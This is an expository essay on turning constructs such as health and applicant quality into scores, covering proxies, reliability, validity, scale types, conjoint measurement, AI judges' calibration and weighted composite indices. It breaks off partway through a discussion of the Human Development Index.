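# Turning qualitative concepts such as health and job-applicant quality into single metrics

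## From a concept to a measure: the basic ideas

Social scientists often assign numbers to things that nobody can observe directly. Employers, hospitals, schools and courts do this every day, now often with software. For example, a ranking program might give an application for an office job 71 out of 100, and a clinic's program might give the same score to a patient with diabetes and a bad knee, based on forms the patient filled in. Each score is calculated from specific data, but it is harder to say what the score measures. The employer would probably say it measures how good the candidate is, and the clinic would probably say it measures how healthy the patient is, yet neither quality appears in the data.

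Social scientists call a concept such as health or job-applicant quality a construct, meaning that people can't observe it directly and must infer it from things they can observe. An operationalisation is a choice of observable quantities, and of a rule for using them, to represent the construct. A proxy is an observable quantity used in place of the construct, as when a hospital uses health care cost to stand for health need. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary from the social sciences into computing. They also describe the measurement model, a statistical statement of how the construct relates to the observable quantities. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat the operationalisation as if it were the construct, and so overlook the differences between the two, which cause much of the harm.

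Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives an example from hiring. A firm wants to rank people by "employee quality", which is the construct. It uses past salary as the proxy, and its measurement model is the person's average salary over the last three years. With invented figures, an applicant who earned 48,000, 50,000 and 52,000 scores 50,000, and another who earned 60,000, 62,000 and 64,000 scores 62,000. The firm rates the second applicant 24 per cent better, even if the two did the same work equally well for employers who paid differently. A third applicant, who earned 60,000, spent a year at home with a sick parent, and then earned 60,000 again, averages 40,000 and comes last. Jacobs's own point is that such a score would carry existing gender and racial pay gaps into the ranking, where they would appear as differences in quality.

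Suppose the firm now uses a learning algorithm to assess applicants, training it on old personnel files to predict salary from a CV. Salary is then the target variable, or label, meaning the recorded outcome that a predictive algorithm learns to predict. The algorithm may become very good at predicting salary, but salary remains as doubtful a measure of quality as it was before.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from political science to split the chain from concept to number more finely, into four stages. The first is the background concept, which is everything people have in mind when they talk about a good employee. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition narrowed from the first. The third is the instruments (forms, scoring rules, classifiers), and the fourth is the measurements themselves. The firm in the salary example skipped the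 second stage. It went from a vague idea straight to a payroll file, so managers and applicants have no definition to object to. Wallach and colleagues think machine learning researchers habitually make this jump. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) includes a rubric for grading research papers on whether they avoid it. A paper earns the top mark only if it defines the construct independently of its dataset and measuring procedure, and the bottom mark if it treats the variable as self-explanatory.

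### Height and socioeconomic status

No measure is free of assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach start with height to make this plain. Does hair count? Do shoes? For a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Once someone has settled these things there is still error in the reading, which they write as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height, ĥₙ is the n-th reading and εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on h. That "if" is an assumption as well. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging any number of such reports gives a very exact wrong answer.

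Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, cannot be measured directly, so researchers infer it from income, wealth, education, occupation and the like. The simplest approach is to use income as the proxy and set status equal to it, s = i. Jacobs and Wallach mention i = 4s² as another possibility. A person with four times the income has four times the status under the first rule but only twice the status under the second. Both rules rank people in the same order, and researchers could not tell from income data alone which is right.

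Income is also harder to measure than it looks. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system totalled the wages that reached a claimant's account in a rolling one-month window. If a claimant received a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall into one window. The system would then count the monthly wage as £2,000 and cut the benefit. Even a perfectly accurate income figure would rank an artist with a large inheritance and few sales near the bottom.

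### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. New York City used to give its teachers "value-added" scores, which estimate how much better or worse a teacher's pupils did in tests than a statistical model had predicted. In *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief*, Clifford (2012), a middle-school teacher, reports that he was in the 6th percentile for 2008–09 and got a 96 a year later. In both years he taught the same grade in the same school, with the same types of pupils, the same curriculum and many of the same lessons. (He also got a 56 in the second year, for a class he taught jointly.) Clifford reasonably concluded that if the 6 was bogus, so was the 96.

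His is a single, memorable case, so it doesn't show how often such swings happened. But according to him, the city's own education department put the margin of error at 35 per cent in mathematics and 53 per cent in English, which is large for a number that could affect a career.

A changed score is not always a fault in the measure, because the construct itself may have changed. A health questionnaire that gave the same result before and after a successful hip replacement would be stable but almost useless. The three-year salary average is extremely reliable, because the same payslips always give the same figure. Averaging over three years also smooths out an unusual bonus, but it doesn't make pay a better indicator of an applicant's quality.

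### Validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, and they insist that validity is a matter of degree and that establishing it takes argument as well as statistics.

A measure has face validity if its scores look plausible. Income has face validity as a measure of status, since it ranks a chief executive above a barista. Clifford's scores of 6 and 96 do not look plausible. Face validity is a weak test, because many people would accept salary as a measure of employee quality.

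A measure has content validity if it captures the whole of the construct and nothing else. This requires stating what the construct means, choosing the right components, and combining them in the right way. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American courts for their risk of reoffending, has a problem with its components. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts people whom the police arrested wrongly and misses people who reoffended but were not caught. One widely used value-added model has a problem with how it combines its components. It treats a pupil's test score as roughly the district average plus a weighted sum of the effects of present and past teachers, but for many pupils learning is probably not so simply additive.

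A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, well-established measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low value-added score but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, a disagreement that should prompt a closer look. Agreement can also mislead when measures share a fault, as COMPAS probably would with any other risk score that relies on arrests.

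A measure also needs discriminant validity, which means it should correlate with measures of *different* constructs only as far as those constructs are related. A good measure of trust, to use an example from *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), should not simply reproduce income or the quality of a country's institutions. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) shows with some arithmetic how the two checks work together. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and the proposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity.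 This suggests that creativity accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variation, though the lower figure is tentative because the test and the task might overlap in something irrelevant. That range is very wide, but most scores in everyday use have no such estimate at all.

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should be related to the construct and were not used to build the measure, as height predicts weight. This differs from the accuracy that machine learning engineers usually report, which is about predicting the target variable itself on new cases. A measure has hypothesis validity if it agrees with what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct. Income, as a measure of status, reproduces the known link between low status and poor health, with exceptions such as students from rich families, who have small incomes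 but good doctors. The two kinds of validity are hard to separate, and some traditions merge them.

Consequential validity covers what happens when people use the measure. If firms hire and pay by past salary, an applicant who is underpaid this year will have a lower salary to show next time, so the score helps create the pattern it is supposed to record. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that such effects are part of validity. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, propose a much simpler definition: a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that scores on the test measure that attribute. On that view, a harmful test could be valid, and the harm would be a reason not to use it. An employer or a hospital is responsible for the harm under either definition.

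### Where the ideas came from

This discussion assumes that a concept is more than the procedure for measuring it, which an influential school once denied. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could read it. In a 1927 book, he answered that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light were, strictly, two concepts. The doctrine became known as operationalism, and psychologists adopted it eagerly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that if the procedure defines the concept, the procedure is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it works. For example, if a firm defined "employee quality" as three-year average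 salary, that measure could never be wrong about anyone. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when taken out of context.

Most later work follows Cronbach and Meehl, who argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws and regularities that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Validating a measure means deriving predictions from this network and checking them. Some psychologists had instead defined an animal's hunger as the time since its last feeding. But an animal that has been running all day needs food more than one that slept, even if both were last fed at the same time, so anyone who thinks of hunger as a bodily need means something more than time since feeding.

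Temperature is their best illustration. People first judged heat by touch, and they took the mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. They then found that different observers read it alike and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. By then the thermometer was a better measure than touch, which shows that a proxy can improve on the judgement it replaced. That improvement depended on a body of physics, and applicant quality has no comparable theory behind it. Even within psychology, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow the 1955 advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

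### Concepts that people go on disputing

The users of a measure have to share the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one person who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not.

For some concepts, this sort of disagreement may be permanent. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, describes an imaginary bowling championship without points or judges, in which the champions are whoever plays best. Supporters of one team care most about speed, others about direction, swerve, or spin. Every bowler needs some of each, so all these views are reasonable, and watching more matches won't settle how to rank the qualities. For Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if people use it to credit someone with an achievement,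 it has several parts that people can rank differently, and it stays open to revision as circumstances change. The people who use it also know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use. His examples include art and democracy.

Gallie holds that the supporters are arguing about one concept as long as they all look back to the same admired model of how to play. This is his reply to the objection that they are using one word for separate concepts, such as fast bowling and straight bowling. Hiring committees often argue in the same way. Two managers can both want "another one like" a colleague who has left, but one remembers how quickly she worked and the other remembers how she handled angry clients.

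Jacobs and Wallach count "quality" among the essentially contested constructs, and they criticise work on fair algorithms that assumes a person's true quality can be accurately inferred from their data. Health arguably belongs among these constructs too, since people disagree about how much freedom from pain matters compared with the ability to work. Some traditions in measurement require everyone to agree on a meaning before measurement begins. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that whoever builds the measure state which meaning it uses, which seems the only practical course. Stating the meaning also makes it harder to present a dispute about values as a technical one.

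### Three separate problems

People who distrust scores tend to conflate several complaints. One is about flattening, which means replacing a person's profile (the list of their separate values) and its context with one number, so that different cases become indistinguishable. For example, an applicant with 9 for technical skill and 5 for writing averages 7, and so does an applicant with 5 and 9. Flattening happens even when every component is accurate and nobody is cheating.

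The choice of measure can be underdetermined even when each candidate is a single quantity. A firm could measure employee quality by salary, supervisors' ratings or how long people stay. There is a case for each, and the concept and the evidence are compatible with all three, but they would rank the same people differently.

The remaining complaint is that a measure may track its construct well for years and then stop doing so once people's jobs depend on it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. For example, some schools began teaching to the test after value-added scores were introduced.

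Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Even if the whole profile is published, a firm must still decide whether salary belongs in it, and applicants can still learn to inflate a better proxy for quality.

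## What kinds of scale a score can have

An applicant who scores 71 out of 100 ranks above one who scores 64 and one who scores 35.5. The kind of scale determines whether we can also conclude from these scores that the first applicant is twice as good as the last, or that the difference in quality between applicants who score 71 and 64 is as large as that between applicants who score 64 and 57.

The standard classification of scales came out of a long dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide the question. The physicist Norman Campbell and his allies argued that measurement requires a physical way of adding, such as laying two rods end to end, and that nobody can do this with two sensations of loudness. The 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. Their test case had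 been a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist Stevens, who replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement, in the broadest sense, means assigning numerals to things according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale. Stevens distinguished them by asking how far someone could change the numbers without losing any of the information in them. Such changes are now called permissible transformations.

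| Scale | Permissible transformation | Statements it supports | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different; which class is most common | Football shirt numbers, diagnosis codes |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More or less; medians and percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Equal or unequal differences; means | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates |
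| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | "Twice as much" | Length, weight |

Each type also supports everything the types above it support. Temperature shows the difference between the last two. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit, so the two steps are equal to each other on either scale. But 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratios differ because each scale's zero is arbitrary. Length has a true zero, so a rod that is twice as long in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

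Salary is also on a ratio scale, which makes it a risky proxy for quality. The firm that ranked people by average pay could correctly say that one applicant had earned 24 per cent more than another, but it had no grounds for saying that she was 24 per cent better, since nobody had shown that quality has a zero or rises in proportion to pay. Health economists do give their scores a zero and a unit, usually by setting death at 0 and full health at 1.

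### Averaging interview grades

Suppose three interviewers grade two applicants from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Applicant A gets 2, 4 and 4, and applicant B gets 3 from everyone, so A leads by 10 points to 9. The firm then relabels the five grades 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, which keeps them in the same order. A now has 2, 6 and 6, and B has three 5s, so B leads by 15 to 14 even though no interviewer has changed their mind about either applicant.

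A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. Let v₂, v₃ and v₄ stand for how good an applicant with each grade really is, supposing that there is such an amount. A comes out ahead if

v₂ + 2v₄ > 3v₃, which is the same as 2(v₄ − v₃) > v₃ − v₂.

A wins if the step from grade 3 to grade 4 is more than half as large as the step from grade 2 to grade 3. With the original labels, both steps are 1, so A wins. With the new labels, the lower step is 3 and the upper step is 1, so A loses. The new labels might be better. If grade 2 means "needs constant supervision", grade 3 means "can do the job" and grade 4 means "can do the job and presents well", the lower step is plausibly much larger than the upper one.

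Anyone who averages the original grades assumes that the steps between them are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same point about surveys that ask how strongly people agree with a statement on a scale from 1 to 7. There is no obvious reason why moving from 5 to 6 should represent the same increase in conviction as moving from 6 to 7. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* summarises a stronger argument by the mathematician Fred Roberts that when nobody knows the spacing, any set of scores that keeps the order is as acceptable as any other.

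The firm could use the median instead. A's middle grade is 4 and B's is 3, so A ranks higher under every permissible relabelling, though the median doesn't reflect how bad the 2 was. Some comparisons of averages also hold under every permissible relabelling. If A had received 3, 4 and 4, for example, none could have put B's average ahead.

Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal scores than many of his followers. He thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly, psychologists should not average scores on them. But he allowed it "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and warned that the averages would be wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal.

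A strict ban would rule out a lot of ordinary research. In an example from *Measured Inference*, a chief executive worried about sexual harassment asks 50 randomly chosen employees for their gender and for a rating from 1 to 7. Under the ban she could not compare women's average rating with men's, and would have to use a test based only on ranks. In *Against Prohibition*, the philosopher of science Larroulet Philippi uses a Bayesian analysis to work out when averages of ordinal scores can support a claim about two groups, and concludes that the general ban is untenable. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi argues that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, and describes the distinction in terms of what researchers believe about the scale. With the interview grades, for example, the interviewers may not know whether the steps are equal but still be confident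 that the upper step is more than half the size of the lower one, which is all that A needs.

### What would justify equal steps

The most developed account of what could justify that sort of confidence is the representational theory of measurement, which Luce and Suppes survey in *Representational Measurement Theory*. It starts from comparisons that people can make, such as which of two objects is heavier. A representation theorem shows that if the comparisons meet certain conditions, there are numbers that mirror them. A uniqueness theorem shows how much choice is left in assigning the numbers, and so which type of scale they form.

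*Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) uses the standard example of rods. Laying rods side by side shows which is longer. If people could do nothing else with rods, any numbers in the right order would do, and length would be ordinal. But people can also lay two rods end to end and find a third that matches the pair, so they can choose numbers that make the length of the joined pair the sum of the two lengths. The other conditions are modest, such as that it makes no difference which rod comes first and that enough copies of a short rod laid end to end will be longer than any given rod. If these conditions hold, the only free choice is the unit, so length has a ratio scale.

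We can't add the quality of two applicants the way we add two lengths by laying rods end to end, and Campbell concluded that psychology had no real measurement. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed another way to measure, now known as additive conjoint measurement, which applies when two factors together affect something that people can rank.

Suppose a manager ranks applicants who differ in interview grade and years of experience. She thinks that having four years' experience instead of two exactly makes up for a drop from grade 3 to grade 2, and that it would also exactly make up for a drop from grade 4 to grade 3. Then she values the two steps equally, which gives the firm some evidence for the original labels. If the drop from grade 4 to grade 3 took far less experience to offset, the evidence would favour something like the new labels. This comparison doesn't assume that every year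 of experience has equal value, because it measures both steps against the same gain from two years to four.

This only works if her judgements fit together. The first condition is independence: if she prefers a higher grade among applicants with two years' experience, she must also prefer it among those with ten. The second is the Thomsen condition, which is easiest to see with test marks in place of grades. Suppose she is indifferent between

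- 80 marks with 2 years, and 70 marks with 5 years;
- 75 marks with 2 years, and 70 marks with 4 years.

The ten marks from 70 to 80 are then worth the move from 2 years to 5, and the first five are worth the move from 2 years to 4. The last five must be worth the move from 4 years to 5, so she should also be indifferent between 80 marks with 4 years and 75 marks with 5 years. If she isn't, no way of scoring marks and years separately and adding the scores will reproduce her judgements.

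If both conditions hold, along with some more technical ones, such scores exist. They form an interval scale, because she could still change the zero of each factor and the unit the factors share. She could say that one gain is worth twice another, but not that one applicant is twice as good as another. The scale would describe only her judgements, and a different manager might produce a different scale or none.

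With three or more factors, the main requirement is a stronger form of independence, in which the trade-off between any two factors does not depend on the level of a third. This implies the Thomsen condition.

### How health and job performance can break the conditions

It is easy to think of cases where the trade-off does depend on a third factor. Consider pain, mobility and mood. A woman in good spirits has friends to visit, and would rather walk freely with moderate pain than use a wheelchair with none. If she were severely depressed and hardly left the house, she might well prefer to be free of pain. Suppose a health score adds a number p for her level of pain, a number m for mobility and a number d for mood. Her first preference requires

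p(moderate) + m(walks) + d(good) > p(none) + m(wheelchair) + d(good).

The mood term cancels, leaving p(moderate) + m(walks) > p(none) + m(wheelchair). Her preference when depressed requires the reverse inequality, since the mood term cancels there too. No choice of numbers or weights satisfies both, so an additive score must get one of her preferences wrong. The case is invented, and only asking people could show how common such reversals are. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects more generally that overall health cannot be quantified the way length can, because it has many dimensions.

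Job performance does not always meet even the two-factor condition. The faster of two payroll clerks is better if both rarely make mistakes, but may be worse if both send one payment in ten to the wrong account, because she misdirects more money before anyone notices.

Some apparent failures of additivity disappear when the score is rescaled. A clerk who handles 10 files an hour finishes 20 in two hours and 40 in four, while one who handles 30 an hour finishes 60 and 120. The faster clerk's lead grows from 40 files to 80, so the effects of speed and time do not add. But the faster clerk is ahead in both shifts, and taking logarithms of the file counts makes the effects additive. No rescaling can remove a reversal of order like the one with the careless clerks. Such a reversal still rules out only additive scores, and Luce and Suppes describe other numerical representations that are not additive.

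### The objection that psychology has never checked

Few everyday scores have gone through any such test. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, the psychologist Michell (1997) divides measurement into the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity and the practical task of finding a way to estimate how much of it there is. He argues that psychologists went straight to the second task. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) argues more harshly that specialists in psychological testing accept that abilities and attitudes are quantities without seriously testing this, and hardly notice that they are assuming it. He partly blames Stevens's definition, under which any rule for assigning numerals counts as measurement.

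Larroulet Philippi's argument in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* depends on the difference between order and quantity, which he illustrates with depression. Suppose Ann is more depressed than Ben, and Ben more than Carl. Ben is more vulnerable to anxiety than Carl, while Ann is more prone to suicidal ideas than Ben. If depression is merely ordinal, there is no fact about which gap is larger, so even a better questionnaire could not discover one.

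The main technical reply concerns item response models, which relate a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance is

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability and β the difficulty. Someone whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of success, whether the question is easy or hard. That is a claim about equal steps, and data can count against it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, point out that researchers routinely test these models and often reject them. They concede that Michell is right about classical test theory, the older approach, which defines a "true score" in such a way that no data could contradict it. They also concede that the newer models never test the assumption of quantity by itself. Researchers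 test it together with other assumptions, for example that only one ability is at work, but they think this is normal in science.

Michell answers that test designers throw out questions that fit the model badly, so a good fit proves little. This seems a fair criticism of much test design. He also argues that if researchers could remove all random error, each person would correctly answer every question up to their level and none above it. The equal steps would disappear, and the results would show only an order. As a sharper test, he would compare an able person's chance of answering a hard question correctly with a less able person's chance on an easy one. Order alone does not predict which chance is higher, so a consistent pattern across many such comparisons would be evidence of something more than order.

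The pragmatic reply is that a scale is justified if it is useful, as Stevens thought, so we can set aside the question of what ability or quality really is. Hand distinguishes measurement that represents how things are related from measurement that helps people predict, and remarks that someone can drive a car well without understanding how it works. If a firm finds that average interview grades predict who will pass probation, it has a good reason to keep averaging them. But that reason covers only the prediction, and would not justify telling B that he is one-tenth worse than A.

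Michell concedes that usefulness sometimes matters in science, but denies that it can show an attribute to be a quantity. He would stop accusing researchers of pathology if they openly treated quantity as an assumption that still needs investigating. The more optimistic researchers grant that today's scales are not quantitative, but point out that temperature took centuries to get from a rough ordering to a proper scale. Larroulet Philippi thinks Michell's argument gives them no reason to give up, because they need not accept his description of what they are trying to measure, but that they now have to produce quantitative scales.

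### AI judges that get the order right and the level wrong

Companies and researchers now often have one AI system grade the work of another, and they tend to choose the judge whose ranking of answers is closest to people's. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested whether matching people's rankings is enough. They used 45,796 ratings that American workers had given to AI responses to workplace tasks. Each worker rated tasks from an occupation in which they reported experience. The scale ran from 1, for work that needed redoing completely, to 9. A 7 meant that the response was just good enough to use without edits, and the researchers counted any score of 7 or more as acceptance. They then compared scores from 33 judge set-ups, built on models from six families, with 4,501 of the workers' ratings.

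The judges were passable at ordering. Given two responses to the same task that workers had scored differently, guessing would put them in the right order half the time. Twenty-five of the set-ups managed at least 60 per cent, and the best reached 65.8. (A simple statistical model trained on the words in the responses reached 64.3, so this was no great feat.)

Workers accepted 61.1 per cent of the responses. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to 97.9 per cent, for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which gave nearly every response the same score. How well a judge ordered responses did little to predict its acceptance rate. Opus and one specially trained judge ordered pairs almost equally well, yet their average scores differed by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Matching the workers' average score did not ensure a similar acceptance rate either.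 OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.12 points above the workers, but its scores bunched near the threshold and it accepted 78.4 per cent.

These differences changed the conclusions about whole occupations. Workers accepted most of the sampled AI responses in 68.7 per cent of the 307 occupations with enough data, while Opus did so in one occupation (0.3 per cent). Someone relying on Opus would therefore conclude that AI work was almost never good enough.

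The problem here is that the judges and the workers gave different scores to the same work. Unequal steps between scores didn't cause it, because counting scores of 7 or more only requires that the scores be ordered. Human interviewers can differ in the same way, and if one person's 3 is another's 4, even the median of their scores is unreliable.

The workers' ratings are a reference point, not the truth, and only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement is noise. But even among the 102 occupations where the workers' verdict was clearest, the judges disagreed with the workers in 15 to 84 per cent of occupations, depending on the judge. Lyu and Thompson could correct the overall acceptance share to within 0.1 percentage points by calibrating the judges on workers' verdicts, but a constant estimated from those verdicts without any judge did about as well.

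## How several qualities are combined into one number

Even if all interviewers used a scale in the same way, and its steps were equal, a firm that grades applicants on several qualities would still have to combine the grades. Suppose it grades three applicants from 1 to 10 for skill, reliability and teamwork. A's profile is 9, 3 and 6, B's is 6, 6 and 6, and C's is 4, 9 and 5. A scoring rule is a function that turns a profile into a number:

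S = f(skill, reliability, teamwork)

Adding up the grades gives all three applicants a score of 18. A is very able but often lets people down, while C is dependable but rather weak at the work. Nobody who saw only the total could tell them apart.

The function is many-to-one, since there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible profiles but only 28 possible totals, from 3 to 30. For example, 73 profiles add up to 18, including 10, 7, 1 and 1, 7, 10, so the firm can't work out an applicant's grades from that total. Weights don't change this. If skill counts for 0.5, reliability for 0.3 and teamwork for 0.2, A and someone with grades of 6, 8 and 6 both score 6.6. The firm could keep all the information by writing the grades side by side, so that A became 090306. But if it then ranked people by that number, one extra point of skill would outweigh any difference in reliability and teamwork.

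### Dominance

Some profiles can be ranked without a scoring rule. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If a fourth applicant, D, gets 2, 3 and 6, then A and B both dominate D, and anyone who thinks all three qualities are good should rank A and B above D, whatever weights they prefer. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because C is better on skill and reliability but one point worse on teamwork. None of A, B and C dominates another either.

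Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, calls the result a partial ordering because it leaves some pairs unranked. The ordering requires agreement about which things are valuable, but not about how valuable they are. It also requires that more of each thing always be better. Years of experience might not meet this condition if the firm considers long experience a drawback in a junior post.

*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves that one profile ranks at least as high as another under every set of weights only if it dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as high on every dimension. Because weights are never negative, a dominant profile can't have the lower weighted sum. If a profile is lower on even one dimension, putting all the weight on that dimension ranks it behind. Dominance also stays the same when the grades are relabelled in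 a way that keeps their order, so it is safe to use with ordinal grades, unlike an average.

The more qualities a firm grades, the less likely it is that one applicant will be better than another on all of them. If the qualities are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two applicants is better on every quality is 1 in 4 with three qualities and 1 in 512 with ten. When each applicant is better on some qualities, their ranking depends on how the firm combines the grades.

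### How far one quality makes up for another

| Rule | A (9, 3, 6) | B (6, 6, 6) | C (4, 9, 5) | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 18 | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | A |
| Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | C |
| Minimum | 3 | 6 | 4 | B |
| Product | 162 | 216 | 180 | B |

A rule is compensatory if a high grade on one quality can make up for a low grade on another. Weighted sums are fully compensatory, and the ratio of two weights gives the rate at which one quality offsets the other. With weights of 0.5 for skill and 0.3 for reliability, one extra point of skill makes up for losing about 1.7 points of reliability. The rate is the same for someone who is never late as for someone who hardly ever turns up, which seems wrong for most jobs.

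B can come first under a weighted sum only if teamwork has the largest weight and reliability the second largest, for example 0.55 for teamwork, 0.25 for reliability and 0.2 for the remaining quality. If we picked weights at random from all possible combinations, A would come first about 48 per cent of the time, C 43 per cent and B 8 per cent. A firm that decides to add up weighted grades therefore makes it unlikely that B, the all-rounder, will come first, perhaps without discussing whether it wants an all-rounder.

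The product depends on proportional changes in the grades, so doubling one grade makes up for halving another. One more point of skill would raise A's product from 162 to 180, but one more point of reliability would raise it to 216, level with B. The product is still compensatory, but low grades reduce it sharply, and a grade of zero would make the whole score zero.

The minimum is non-compensatory because only the worst grade counts. It can therefore give two applicants the same score even when one dominates the other. An applicant with grades of 6, 10 and 10 dominates B, but both score 6, so the firm needs a further rule to separate them.

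The ordinary average, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + x₃ᵖ) / 3)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the grades and ranks people in the same order as the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest grade. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that a power mean has the same drawbacks as an ordinary average once the grades are on a suitably transformed scale. For the geometric mean, that scale is the logarithm of each grade. The choice of p changes how much a high grade can compensate for a low one, but people with very different grades can still get the same score.

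Many institutions also use cut-offs. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, note that universities often use minimum test scores and school grades to eliminate applicants before assessing the rest of their applications. A firm that required at least 5 for reliability would reject A, and one that required at least 5 for skill would reject C. A cut-off stops other strengths from making up for a low score only when that score falls below the line. A cut-off of 5 excludes a 4 but treats a 5 and a 10 the same.

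Health needs more than one rule for combining qualities. Strong lungs don't make up for failing kidneys, but many people would accept some pain to walk further. The single values that health economists give to health states therefore have to let gains in some qualities make up for losses in others, at least in part.

### Choices that come before the weights

The grades in the example share a scale, but real data rarely do. Skill might be a test mark out of 100, and reliability a count of days absent. A common solution is to rescale each quality so that the lowest applicant in the pool gets 0, the highest gets 1 and the others fall in between in proportion:

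x′ = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the firm rescales the grades of A, B and C this way and then adds them with equal weights, A scores 2.0, B scores 1.9 and C scores 1.0, so the three are no longer tied. Before rescaling, teamwork hardly affected the order because its grades differed by only one point. Rescaling makes that one-point difference count as much as the six-point difference in reliability.

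Suppose D also applies. D's 2 for skill widens the range of skill grades from five points to seven, so each skill point counts for less. A still scores 2.0, but B rises to 2.07 and gets the job. D had no chance of beating either of them, but D's application changed which one won. The firm could avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, but someone would have to decide where to put them.

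The choice of qualities also affects who wins. If the firm leaves out teamwork, A and B have 12 points each and C wins with 13. Leaving out a quality is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and every score leaves out many qualities that somebody might care about.

Correlated qualities can count twice. Suppose the firm adds punctuality, and the grades match those for reliability: 3 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. The totals become 21, 24 and 27, and C wins. The four weights are equal, but half the total weight is now on what is really one quality. Equal weights are often a good default for prediction, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued, but how much each underlying quality counts depends on how someone divided the list.

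The firm can reasonably use two measures of reliability. If each is noisy, it can average them and enter the result once. But when two measures are correlated, the firm can't tell from the correlation alone whether they record one quality or two qualities that often occur together.

### The Human Development Index under other weights

The United Nations Development Programme publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by combining health, education and standard of living. Until 2010 the index was a simple average of the three. Foster and colleagues tested how far its ranking of 177 countries for 2004 depended on the equal weights. Four of the top six countries show the problem:

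| Country | Health | Education | Standard of living | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.925 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Sweden | 0.922 | 0.982 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Ireland | 0.882 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| Canada | 0.919 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.950 |

Australia leads Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland leads Canada by the same margin. Australia scores at least as high as Sweden on every component, so no change of weights can put Sweden ahead. But Canada scores well above Ireland on health, so giving health more weight could reverse their order.

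To measure how secure a lead is, Foster and colleagues use

r = G / (G + L)

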